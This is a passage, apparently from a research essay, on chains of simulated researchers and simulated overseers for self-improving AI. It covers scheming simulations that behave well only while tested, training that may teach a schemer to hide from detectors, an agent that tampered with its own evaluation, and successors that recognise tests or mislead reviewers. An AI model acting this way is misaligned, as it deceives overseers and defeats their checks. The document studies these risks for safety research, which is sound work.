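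Clymer suggested a way for a simulation to create something more capable than itself. Many copies of the three-month researcher might together produce the work one researcher would in six months, and the next model could learn from that work. He also bet that ten copies with three months each could verify that a six-month simulation was as competent as the real researcher would be after six months.

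Clymer proposes going in steps because of distribution shift. An AI that has only done short tasks under supervision might behave differently when asked to do decades of unsupervised research. In the chain, no simulation faces more than a doubling in task length. If one behaves well while the three-month simulation is testing it, then badly when it has to create its own successor, Clymer thinks the most likely explanation is that it was pretending during the tests. This would be a form of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to comply. Each simulation therefore has to build a more capable version and make sure that version isn't scheming.

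Clymer accepted that small errors could still add up, but argued that a faithful simulation of a careful researcher would watch for them. It could create a varied population of simulations, likely to go wrong in slightly different ways, which would notice and repair one another's faults. He compared the process to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but goes over the rim after a hard enough one. He did not know whether simulated researchers would behave like this, but he thought they could investigate the question as well as living researchers could. That was enough for him because he was asking only whether handing over would be safer than keeping people in charge, and people also make mistakes, and some might leak secrets or sabotage the work.

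Another commenter doubted that a sudden change for the worse has to come from pretence. A musician who is genuinely kind and well-behaved may do terrible damage if put in charge of a country's economy, because they lack a skill the job requires. In the same way, an AI could behave better than any human in every familiar situation and still reason badly about a new moral problem. Disagreement among several AIs would not reliably expose the mistake, since good moral reasoners also disagree.

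Clymer answered that developers would have to show separately that the AI was as skilled as the best human experts. He added that it wouldn't need to solve new, high-stakes moral problems, because people would train it to follow instructions and could tell it not to do anything they would obviously dislike. The commenter asked whether these systems weren't meant to make almost all the decisions about their own successors. That is a strong reply in the case of a simulated overseer, because the reviewer who has to decide whether shorter explanations are acceptable has no instruction that settles it, and a loop that runs for long enough will produce many such questions.

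### Whether the first step already fails

Yudkowsky did not think the chain could start, because he doubted that anyone could train an "actress" to simulate him without her becoming dangerous. He thought a mind able to do it would already have begun to reflect on itself and make itself more coherent. If he is right, the three-month simulation is already a capable AI with purposes of its own, and short steps from there would lead to more capable versions of that AI.

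Clymer said he would not be surprised if early simulations became dangerous by default. He thought preventing this was most of the work left for human researchers, and his own main job. Once people had an early simulation that wasn't scheming, it could take over the job of making the next one safe. Both men therefore thought the outcome depended on the first simulation, but they disagreed about whether people could make it safe. Clymer expected experiments to show how, but left his reasons for optimism to later posts.

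Yudkowsky also compared the plan to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, until the people at the bottom are really in charge of a government. Clymer accepted the description if "controlling" was changed to "creating". He did not claim that the original humans could restrain a simulation capable of a thousand years' research. The three-month simulation restricts the six-month one while testing it on short tasks, then trusts it to create the 12-month one. By the end, the humans cannot stop the latest simulation, but they have good reason to trust it if every judgement along the way was sound.

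The original humans would benefit more from an overseer that could still reject a successor. In the chain, only the immediately preceding simulation can do that.

### What to do with a simulation that schemes

Clymer gave the example of a simulation that decides to do its six-month tasks safely and then betray its makers once it has the job of creating a successor. He would want to catch such reasoning, and thought developers or earlier simulations might be able to detect it.

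One critic expected that training the simulation until the detector found nothing would produce a better schemer, because it is much easier to train away the signs of scheming than the scheming itself. The critic would also have been very surprised if the three-month simulation did not scheme on the first attempt, and so did not consider scheming a rare accident that the plan could leave for later.

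Another proposal is to use the detector only for *validation*. If it flags a model, the developers discard that model and train a new one by a different method, without training on the detector's output. This is usually compared to testing an image classifier. In principle, a developer could adjust the training settings until the classifier had in effect memorised a separate test set, but this would take an impractical number of attempts.

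Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers have 100 training methods, of which 20 produce an honest simulation and 80 produce a schemer. Their detector flags 80% of schemers and 5% of honest simulations. If they discard every flagged model, 19 honest simulations and 16 schemers remain, so a randomly chosen remaining model has a 54% chance of being honest. If they instead train all 100 models until the detector flags none of them, and the training only teaches schemers to hide, the chance stays at 20%. Validation is clearly better here, although 54% is a poor basis for handing over the development of AI. If only one method in 100 produced an honest simulation, a model that passed validation would have about a 5% chance of being honest. The value of validation therefore depends heavily on whether the critic's guess that early simulations will nearly always scheme is right.

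Another commenter pointed out that validation is still a form of selection, though a slower one. It steers the search towards models whose scheming is hard to detect, and nobody knows how many of those are safe. The supporter of validation replied that this problem might not arise if developers try methods at random and reject the ones that fail, but did not explain why. In the example above, random search does raise the share of honest survivors. But real developers would learn from each failure and try something similar to whatever came closest to passing, so the detector's blind spots would affect the result more.

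Clymer suggested keeping one detection tool in reserve to check whether training against another had removed the scheming or only its signs. If a tool proved easy to fool, researchers could look for one that was harder to fool. The original critic replied that researchers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the scheming or just hidden it, and called this the central difficulty. The critic compared publishing the plan without solving this to explaining how to build a nuclear reactor, down to the cooling towers, but not how to stop the uranium going critical. Clymer agreed that researchers would need to constantly question whether they were fooling themselves.

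Other researchers consider the effect of such training an open question that experiments could help answer. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests studying it with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. After training on a few examples, a model might become less inclined to cheat in general, or it might stop cheating only in those cases and very similar ones. Developers who catch a possible schemer only a few times would need to know which is more likely. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which discusses training against tools that watch a model's reasoning, cautiously favours using some signals from these tools in training, and perhaps many.

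Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes a more direct attempt, made with OpenAI, which applied the company's deliberative alignment technique to its models o3 and o4-mini, training in some environments and testing in others. He also considers scheming difficult to train against because a schemer is deceptive. Separate test environments can show whether better behaviour extends beyond the training cases, but they are less informative about a model that recognises a test. A simulation waiting for the moment when it creates its successor would have strong reason to recognise one.

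### Work that copies cannot share

Another critic criticized Clymer's account of how a three-month researcher could create a six-month one. Some calculations must be done in sequence because each step needs the result of the last. Extra copies barely speed them up unless the number of copies grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls such problems inherently serial, and its examples include mathematical reasoning and sequential decision-making.

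A standard formula for parallel computing shows how restrictive this is. If a fraction *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *k* copies can share the rest perfectly, the job takes

s + (1 − s)/k

of the time that one worker would need. For ten copies to do six months' work in three, this has to be at most one half, so no more than 44% of the work can be sequential. If more than half of it is, no number of copies will be enough.

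The copies could instead work one after another, each leaving notes for the next. If they run much faster than people, the extra time hardly matters. But each copy would know about earlier work only from the notes, and the critic thought that many problems could not be solved if the work had to be handed over this way every few months. For example, a reviewer who is growing suspicious of a successor may be unable to explain why in writing that would worry anyone else.

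The theoretical limit disappears if each copy does something trivial, such as acting as one logic gate in an enormous circuit. But the researcher's good judgement is then no longer a safeguard, because the circuit's behaviour depends on how someone wired it. The critic argued more generally that a system made of safe parts need not be safe, and added that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this experiment years earlier without any success.

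The objection is more damaging to Clymer's account of building the next simulation than to his account of checking it. Ten copies could divide a successor's transcripts between them, and one good counterexample from any of them might be enough for a rejection. They would do worse at spotting a gradual change in a long line of reasoning, since that may require somebody to follow the whole line. (The critic did not distinguish between building and checking.)

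Clymer largely conceded the point. He had described the chain in detail to make disagreements easier to find, and he didn't expect it to scale efficiently. He expected people instead to train AI agents smarter than themselves, mostly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and then to fine-tune them on work that is harder to check, using the best oversight available. Those agents would create smarter successors in much the same way until they found something better, so the later generations would not need to be simulations of anyone.

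The critic then asked why good performance on checkable tasks should carry over to judging whether the next AI is safe, which nobody can easily check. Clymer answered that the final training would teach the agents to imitate how people improve their opinions over time. He would test whether a successor responds to new evidence and changes its mind as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it did, and it wasn't scheming, he would expect it to reach conclusions about as good as theirs after long reflection.

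This answers the essay-contest puzzle better than a verdict predictor could, because an imitation of the judges' thinking might eventually find the flaw in their forecast. But it works only if the judges have good habits for changing their minds. If they were giving prizes to reassuring essays because everyone around them was reassured, a faithful imitation could spend a century finding more sophisticated reasons to agree with everyone else.

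### How errors build up

Suppose each handover from one generation to the next has a probability *p* of preserving the values that matter, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance that *n* handovers all preserve them is *pⁿ*:

| Chance that each handover succeeds | After 12 handovers | After 50 handovers | After 200 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

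The table has a column for 12 handovers because Clymer's chain would be fairly short. Starting from three months, 12 doublings give 1,024 years of simulated work. Each of the last few doublings is a small step as a ratio, but nobody has ever watched a person think for centuries, so there would be no real example to compare the simulation with. A self-improvement loop that produces a new generation every few weeks, however, could reach 50 handovers in a few years.

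Developers would struggle to find out which row applies to them. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 comparable handovers without a failure, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. No loop is likely to provide that many, and the later handovers would differ from the earlier ones anyway.

If 0.99 is instead the success rate of each handover taken separately, the chance that all 50 succeed depends on whether failures tend to occur together. That chance is still 0.61 if failures are independent, 0.99 if the same hidden flaw would ruin either all the handovers or none, and 0.5 if no two handovers could fail together. A shared cause of failure therefore makes the whole chain more likely to be sound, but a chain that fails this way contains no sound generation that could notice the flaw.

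The chance of restoring lost values can matter more than the chance of losing them. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of losing the relevant values and, once they are lost, each later handover has a 20% chance of restoring them. After 50 handovers, the chance that the current generation has the right values is about 95%, and it stays there for longer chains. If the chance of restoring them is only 1%, it is about 68% after 50 handovers and keeps falling towards 50%. In Clymer's analogy of a ball in a bowl, the chance of restoring the values corresponds to the steepness of the sides.

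A 20% chance of repair is hard to explain if each generation answers only to the one before, because a generation that has lost a value has little reason to restore it. The correction would have to come from something that still has the original standard, such as a living person or an unaltered model of the original reviewers, and the current generation would have to let it intervene.

Values can also change gradually, rather than being either preserved or lost. If each of 50 handovers shifts a standard slightly in a random direction, the typical total change is about seven times one shift, because many of the shifts cancel. If all the shifts go in the same direction, the total is 50 times one shift. Explanations probably get steadily shorter in this second way, because shortening them saves effort at every handover and nothing pushes to make them longer.

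### Consulting several generations

A panel could combine a model of the original reviewer with generations 28 and 29. The model would apply the reviewer's original standard, and the later systems would understand the successor. The panel adds less safety the more often its members make the same mistake.

Suppose a successor passes only if all three members approve it, and each member misses 10% of bad successors. If their errors are independent, one bad successor in 1,000 gets through. If 5% of bad successors have some feature that deceives all three members, at least 5% get through, which is at least 50 times as many. The second figure is more realistic for generations that descend from one another, because much of what generation 29 learned came from generation 28. Models from a development branch that split off long ago might share fewer of these errors.

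A majority vote would be a poor way to combine the verdicts. If the later generations have both come to accept thin explanations, they will outvote the original reviewer's model every time, and adding generations 26 and 27 may only enlarge the majority. Giving her model a veto avoids this. But a model that rejects whatever it doesn't understand would use the veto constantly. The later generations would then have to explain the successor to it, which brings back the risk of a misleading explanation. Developers could limit the risk by having generations 28 and 29 write their explanations without seeing each other's, and by giving her model the raw transcripts to check them against. They could also ask it about what she was competent to judge, such as whether the successor hides its reasoning or resists correction, and leave the technical merits to the others.

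Vetoes also stop good successors. If each of the panel's three members independently rejects 5% of good successors, about 14% of them will fail to get unanimous approval. That may be few enough for living people to review the disputed cases themselves, and their verdicts would give the developers new evidence about which member was wrong.

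## What must the simulator's data cover, and what could archived branches add?

Whichever people or systems the simulator models, its accuracy on new successors depends on how well its data cover the kinds of case those successors produce. A ratio from reinforcement learning theory turns this coverage into an upper limit on the simulator's error rate, but the limit is probably too high to be useful for a loop that records only a single line of accepted successors. An archive of development branches (lines of systems that split off from another line at some version) could lower the limit a great deal, but only for kinds of case that at least one branch has produced.

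### Extending an error rate to new cases

Let μ be the distribution of cases with real human verdicts, so that μ(x) is the share of those cases that are of kind x. Let ν be the distribution of cases that a later generation produces. The ratio ν(x)/μ(x) is then how many times more common a kind of case is in use than in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If e(x) is the simulator's error rate on cases of kind x, meaning how often it disagrees with the person it models, then

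error under ν = Σ ν(x)e(x) = Σ [ν(x)/μ(x)] μ(x)e(x) ≤ C × Σ μ(x)e(x) = C × error under μ

The inequality comes from replacing every ratio with the largest one. If the simulator errs on 1% of the judged cases and C is 20, its error rate in use could be as high as 20%.

That worst case can happen. Suppose successors with very short explanations make up 1% of the judged cases and 20% of a later generation's cases. A simulator that gets all of these wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 1% on the judged cases and 20% in use. Another simulator with the same 1% error rate on the judged cases, but whose mistakes all concern successors with full explanations, has an error rate of about 0.8% in use. The developers can't tell from the 1% alone which of these simulators they have.

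If none of the judged cases has a short explanation, the share of such cases in the data is zero and C is infinite. The simulator may still judge successors with short explanations correctly, but its test results put no limit on how often it will be wrong about them.

C is a standard quantity in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act only from a fixed set of recorded experience. It is called a *concentrability coefficient*. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it as the largest ratio of how often a policy takes an action in a given situation to how often that combination appears in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which credits the idea to Munos and Szepesvári, reports a proof that the amount of data sufficient for a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to C. If C is infinite,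 no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that produced the data.

How much the data must cover depends on the goal. According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), most offline reinforcement learning theory requires data on everything that any policy might do, but data on what the best policy does are enough to learn a policy that competes with it. For an overseer, the narrower requirement would mean covering only the successors that arise when every verdict is right. That is probably too little, because after one mistaken acceptance the next candidates come from a system that should have been rejected, and the simulator has to detect that something is wrong with them.

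Data can still be useful when C is infinite. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) gives an example with three actions in which the paper's method keeps its guarantee even though the best action never appears in the data. The mistaken estimate in the example is also wrong about the two actions that do appear, so the mistake can be detected from the data. Similarly, verdicts on long explanations could show how a reviewer would treat short ones if every plausible model of her that fits those verdicts made the same prediction. This would not have worked for Cohen's household, where the two candidate policies made different predictions.

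Developers can't calculate C in advance, because the later generation does not exist yet. Even in ordinary offline learning, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, nobody can compute it exactly from the data when it depends on an unknown best policy, so researchers use approximations. Developers could adapt a method that Pope describes for comparing a model with its precursor. Researchers sample interactions from both models, cluster the combined texts by concept, and measure each model's share of every cluster. In his example, 90% of the texts in a cluster of positive statements about geese come from the newer model. If the two samples were the same size, the ratio for that cluster is 9. Developers could compare a candidate successor with the already judged systems in the same way, but they would tend to underestimate C, because the samples may miss rare kinds of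 behaviour.

### What a single line of successors leaves out

The easiest record to keep is the sequence of accepted successors that led to the current system. After 50 generations it contains 50 acceptances, and a verdict predictor that accepts everything matches all of them. The record has few or no rejected designs, so it shows little about what makes the reviewer reject a design. It also has few failures, because most accepted successors have passed their tests.

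The main line's data also contains nothing from branches the developers didn't pursue. Suppose that at generation 12 they could add either long-term memory or better search tools, and they chose the tools. No verdict in the main line would then concern a system with long-term memory. If generation 30 then proposes adding one, perhaps because it has become good enough to make the idea work, the simulator has to judge a kind of change that no reviewer has considered.

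Even without such jumps, small differences between generations compound. If no kind of case is more than 1.5 times as common in one generation as in the generation before, C can still reach 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, after ten generations. With a 1% error rate on the original cases, the error rate in use could then be as high as 58%. The true rate might be far lower, but confirming that would require new verdicts.

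### How self-improving agents store their branches

Some self-improving coding agents already keep their old branches. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that starts with one agent and grows a tree of modified versions. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version relies on tests instead of proofs. The language model inside the agent stays fixed, while the code around it changes, including its tools and the steps it follows to solve a problem. Each round works like this:

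1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The rule for picking a parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, its weight is

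1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. Only agents with a perfect score are ineligible. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27. The system is therefore nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker but less explored agent. Even an agent that solves only 20% has some chance.

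Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Without an archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
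| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the system gained three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other, because a bad modification made later improvements harder. The archive let the search go back to an earlier agent. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned its lineage. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The larger gaps are therefore probably not due to luck, although these runs do not measure how much the reduced versions vary.

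*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) picks parents by how well their descendants do. It pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants, and uses the overall pass rate to estimate how promising that part of the tree is. Suppose agent A passed 6 of its own 10 tests, but its children passed only 9 of 30. Agent B passed 4 of 10, and its children passed 18 of 30. A's part of the tree has a pass rate of 15/40, or 38%, and B's has 22/40, or 55%, so B is the better parent even though A is the better programmer. The system then draws a random value for each agent from a range that narrows as test results accumulate, and expands the agent with the highest draw, so it doesn't always choose the one with the highest pass rate.

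The Huxley version also separates testing from modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on a whole batch of tasks, whereas the Huxley version can test a single agent on one more task and stop testing agents that look poor. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley version improved a starting agent from 40% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin system, and took less than half as much computing time. Both systems store earlier agents, so these results compare ways of using an archive and don't show whether having one helps.

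*Hyperagents* (2026) uses the same kind of archive, though in the main experiments the agents can't rewrite the rule that selects parents. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), another system, Dream-RSI, builds replay simulations from the histories of past discoveries to improve how it explores.

All these archives are used to search for more capable agents. Zhang and colleagues note that theirs also gives people a traceable history of changes to review and roll back. But that history contains code and test scores, not human verdicts, and the search chooses which branches to grow by their performance, not by how much a reviewer's opinion of them would teach a simulator. The archive also leaves out failed agents. About 39 of the 80 agents generated on SWE-bench could no longer edit code and were never added.

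### What an overseer could learn from abandoned successors

An archive for an overseer would keep abandoned successors, the human verdicts on them, and a record of what they and their descendants did later. (I infer this use from how archives work; the papers that describe them don't propose it.) Suppose the reviewer rejects the terse successor to generation 7. That branch would ordinarily end there, but the developers could let the rejected successor keep producing successors in an isolated test environment for five more generations and ask the reviewer about each one.

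Her rejection looks justified if the later systems turn out to have been hiding serious faults behind their short explanations, but she may have been too strict if their work stays sound and she can check it by other means. Either way, the simulator gets verdicts on a kind of system that the main line never produced, and the developers can compare her first verdict with what followed.

Later behaviour is worth recording because a new system's test results may reveal little about how its branch will develop. Wang and colleagues compared the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine with the best result among each agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot (1 would be a perfect correlation). Their estimate, which uses results from other descendants, reached 0.78 and 0.63. These figures concern programming ability, and nobody knows whether safety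 is easier or harder to predict. But a reviewer who sees only the new successor may well have similar difficulty predicting how safe its descendants will be.

It would be better to show the reviewer the later record and ask what she now thinks the right decision was on the original evidence than to simply replace her verdict with the outcome. A successor with a 10% chance of causing serious harm will usually cause none, and accepting it may still have been a mistake. The simulator would then learn to predict her revised verdict from the original evidence alone, because the later record will not exist when it has to judge a new successor. It would be modelling a better-informed version of the reviewer, so the developers would have to test it against her revised verdicts as well.

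Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues did something similar with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system in which AI reviewers of scientific papers improve alongside AI writers. The reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers therefore rewarded the next reviewer for catching AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted. They also scored the new reviewer on real examples with known answers, so that it could not succeed by rejecting everything. It accepted 31% of papers by the best AI writer, while a reviewer from an earlier type of system accepted 86%.

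Stored outputs can evidently make an evaluator stricter. But the task was easier than judging successors, because the developers knew which papers an AI had written and did not have to wait for consequences. Nobody has comparable labels showing whether an abandoned successor would have been safe.

Consequences can take a long time to appear. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model of evolving agents to show that when an evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants makes the agents adapt faster to that target without correcting it. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct their behaviour, but perhaps slowly. The abandoned branches in an overseer's archive must therefore run long enough for harm to appear, and by then the main line may be many generations further on. Developers could run the branches faster than the main line or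 delay the main line, but delaying it gives up some of the speed that made a simulated overseer attractive.

### How much the branches could lower the limit

Suppose a tenth of the training data comes from branches with the same distribution as ν. The new distribution of judged cases is

μ′(x) = 0.9μ(x) + 0.1ν(x)

This is never less than 0.1ν(x), so ν(x)/μ′(x) is at most 10, and so is C, even if it was infinite before. If C was 20, the most under-represented kind of case now has a ratio of 20/(0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or about 6.9. In general, if a share *s* of the data comes from such branches, C is at most 1/*s*. For a reviewer with 2,000 earlier verdicts, about 220 verdicts on the branches would make up a tenth of the data.

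The simulator still has to learn from the new verdicts. If its error rate stays at 1% on the old cases but is 30% on the branches, its error rate on the combined data is 3.9%. Multiplying by 10 gives a limit of 39%, which is now finite but still too high to be reassuring.

Developers could also estimate the 30% directly by holding back some of the branch cases and testing the simulator on them. If it disagreed with the reviewer on 4 of 200, its error rate on that kind of case would probably be between 0.5% and 5%, and developers wouldn't need to multiply by C. A few hundred verdicts are more useful for testing a simulator than for training it to make a subtle judgement, so this may be the more valuable use of an archive.

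All of this assumes that the branches resemble the later generation. If some kind of case is four times as common in the later generation as in the branches, and the branches make up a tenth of the data, the guaranteed limit on C rises from 10 to 40. If neither the branches nor the main line contains such a case, C is infinite again.

Developers can prepare for several possible futures, but only by dividing their data among them. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the term *coverability* for the lowest C that any choice of data could achieve. Suppose the next generations could develop in any of ten directions that have no cases in common, and nobody knows which one they will take. The best plan is to give each direction a tenth of the data, which makes C 10 whichever direction they take. With a hundred directions, C is 100. An archive therefore helps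 most when developers can narrow down the directions the loop might take.

Continuing an abandoned branch also changes the learning problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes coverage in offline learning as "inherited, not constructed", whereas a system that can act for itself can gather data where it has too little. Developers who choose which branches to continue are partway between the two. They might pick branches on which reviewers disagree, or branches where the clustering method finds behaviour that is rare among the judged cases. A search for capability would often pick different branches.

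### Problems that more branches would not solve

The branches of one archive share an ancestor, and usually a development team and a set of tests. If every branch in the Hyperagents experiment had split off after the instruction to skip certificate checks appeared, none would show what the system was like without it. Forty branches can therefore contain much less information than forty unrelated systems. If the branches' results have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, all forty together estimate an average about as precisely as three independent results would.

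The reviewers can share a blind spot too. If none of them thinks to check how a system handles security certificates, their verdicts will be wrong in the same way on every branch, and so will the simulator's. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets out two conditions for an independent check: the test tasks must have played no part in selecting changes, and the grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge used in development. A branch that the developers held back from training meets only the first condition if the reviewer used in development also judges it.

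Rerunning the whole loop from the beginning, preferably with a different base model, would give more independent branches. Few projects do this. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving and found that 22% had checked the results of two or more complete reruns.

Old verdicts can also become outdated. A reviewer who once let successors use the internet freely may refuse after a security incident. When a new evaluator replaces an old one in the Red Queen system, Iacob and colleagues delete the old one's scores, because keeping them left the ranking of agents almost unchanged. Deleting a person's verdicts would be riskier, because they may be the only ones on an abandoned branch and the older standard may be worth keeping. Developers could store the date and reasons with each verdict and have current reviewers judge a random sample again.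 If the reviewers reverse 15 of 100, a simulator that matched the old verdicts perfectly would disagree with current reviewers on about 15% of those cases.

Some archived branches may have been good mainly at winning approval. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which accepted changes kept passing their tests although the robot never completed its task. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine project tampered with its own evaluation. If a successor's misleading report persuades a human reviewer, adding her verdict to the data lowers C but also teaches the simulator to accept such reports. C falls because the formula depends only on whether a kind of case is present and assumes the reviewer's verdict is correct. Raw logs of what each system did would help more than the reports it wrote for reviewers, especially if its later behaviour contradicts those reports.

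Selecting which cases to store can introduce another bias. Replay buffers keep a selection of old training examples so that a model doesn't forget what it learned from them. Pope warns that a small bias in the selection can grow, because earlier selections influence later ones. A simulator that selected cases to archive might keep discarding those it classified as routine, including ones it had confidently misjudged. Developers could avoid this by keeping a random sample. The sample might not need to be large, since Pope cites researchers at Meta who preserved nearly all of a model's earlier performance with a buffer containing 1% of the old data.

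Some of the most informative branches would also be the most dangerous to continue. If a reviewer rejects a successor because she suspects it of scheming, its later behaviour would be excellent evidence about her judgement, but collecting that evidence means letting the suspected schemer build more capable versions of itself. Strict isolation reduces the danger, but the results are less informative if the system recognises it is being tested.

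Finally, an archive can't contain cases that require abilities none of its branches had. The first successor that can reliably tell a test from real use, for example, will have no precedent in any branch, and C will be infinite for the cases in which that ability matters. Reviewers could give verdicts on written descriptions of such a system beforehand, but they might decide differently about a real one. Once it exists, developers can keep it isolated, collect verdicts on it and use them to prepare the simulator for later systems with the same ability. The simulator can't supply the first of those verdicts, so the loop has to wait for a person whenever a successor does something new.

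## How faithful must the simulation be?

A simulator could match the reviewer's verdicts on average, match them in the few cases where a mistake would be disastrous, or reach them the same way she does. Average agreement is the easiest to measure but the least useful.

### What agreement can hide

Suppose a reviewer would reject 100 of 10,000 successors as dangerous. Simulator A accepts everything, so it agrees with her on 99% of cases but lets through every dangerous successor. Simulator B rejects all 100 dangerous successors, along with 300 harmless ones that she would have accepted. It agrees with her on only 97% of cases, but it is a much better overseer.

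If 1% of successors are dangerous, a test of 100 randomly chosen cases would include about one, so it could easily fail to reveal that a simulator misses dangerous successors. To be 95% confident that a simulator misses fewer than 5% of them, developers would need it to catch about 59 in a row, and finding that many would take about 5,900 verdicts. Developers could instead plant known faults in good successors, which takes less work, but the result would apply only to faults like the ones they thought to plant.

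A simulator may get every dangerous test case right for the wrong reasons. Suppose the reviewer checks a successor's explanations against transcripts of what it did, and the dishonest explanations in the test set all happen to be short. A simulator that only checked length would catch all of them, but it would then accept a successor that wrote long, dishonest explanations. A simulator that reasoned as the reviewer does would compare those explanations with the transcripts too.

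Fidelity to how a reviewer reaches her verdicts is hard to test. Developers can check whether the simulator opens the same transcripts and asks the same questions as she does, but it might ignore the answers. The simulator also doesn't have to copy everything about her. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives the example of an AI assistant that doesn't need to model how its user bends her wrist when flossing. But nobody has a list of the habits that affect a reviewer's verdicts, and some of them, such as getting bored after forty transcripts, may not be worth copying.

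How faithful the simulation must be depends on its job. If it only discards obvious failures before human reviewers look at the rest, it only needs to match the simulated person's verdicts on those failures. If it makes the final decision on new kinds of successor AI, there are no verdicts from that person to compare it with, and the main reason to trust it is that it reasons as she would.

### How mistakes build up in a long task

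A human imitation reaches its verdict through a series of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. It opens a transcript, notices something, asks for a test and reads the result. If it makes a mistake that the reviewer it imitates would never have made, it may end up in a situation that her records don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and *ε* the imitation's error rate per step, measured in situations that the real person gets into. In the worst case, one mistake leads to mistakes at every later step. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most about *ε*, and it can then spoil *T* − *t* + 1 steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

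ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

With an error rate of 0.1%, the sum in the middle comes to about five mistakes for a review of 100 steps and about 20, or four times as many, for a review of 200 steps.

Ross and Bagnell also found a way to reduce the limit from *T*²*ε* to *Tε*, which is 0.1 mistakes for the 100-step review. They let a partly trained imitation act, ask the person what she would have done in the situations it gets into, and train it on her answers, so that it has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. But Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the better limit requires approximate recoverability, meaning roughly that a competent person could recover from a mistake with limited loss. The corrections also take the person's time. In a related method that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, the number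 of human decisions needed for the guarantee grows with the square of the task's length.

An imitation can probably recover from most mistakes within a review, for example by rereading a transcript it misread. It may not be possible to recover from accepting a bad successor, especially if that successor then helps design the tests for the next one. Corrections can therefore make each review more reliable without protecting equally well against mistakes across generations.

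These results also assume that the environment restarts, so that a learner can begin again after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues give the counterexample of a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client. Developers can rerun a single review as often as they like, but once an accepted successor has changed the company's code and tests, they may not be able to restore everything it affected.

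### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues proved a result about imitating a person in environments that never restart. Their imitator keeps a set of candidate models of the person and updates each model's probability whenever she makes a decision. A candidate belongs to the top set of plausible models if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and every more probable candidate. A smaller *α* keeps more candidates in this set.

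The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one whenever the candidates disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person instead.

Of the two candidate policies for Cohen's household, one accepted successors with short explanations 90% of the time and the other 50%. Cohen's earlier design would have chosen the more probable policy and frozen it. If both policies are in the top set, the new imitator accepts a successor with a short explanation with probability 0.5, rejects it with probability 0.1 and asks the household with probability 0.4. The household's answers gradually make the wrong policy less probable until it drops out of the top set and the imitator stops asking.

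Cohen and colleagues tested this on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of her. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked her for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Clients made requests in only about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator needed help with roughly 4% of requests.

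The general results use *w*, the probability that the imitator initially gives to the true model of the person. The true model stays in the top set for ever with a probability of at least

1 − α/w

The imitator also asks for help less and less often. If *A* is the number of possible actions, the cubes of its probabilities of asking, added up over its whole lifetime, have an expected total of at most

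s = Aα⁻³(24/w + 12)

Finally, take any bad event that would happen within *t* steps with probability *p* if the person made every decision. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model is in the top set is at most

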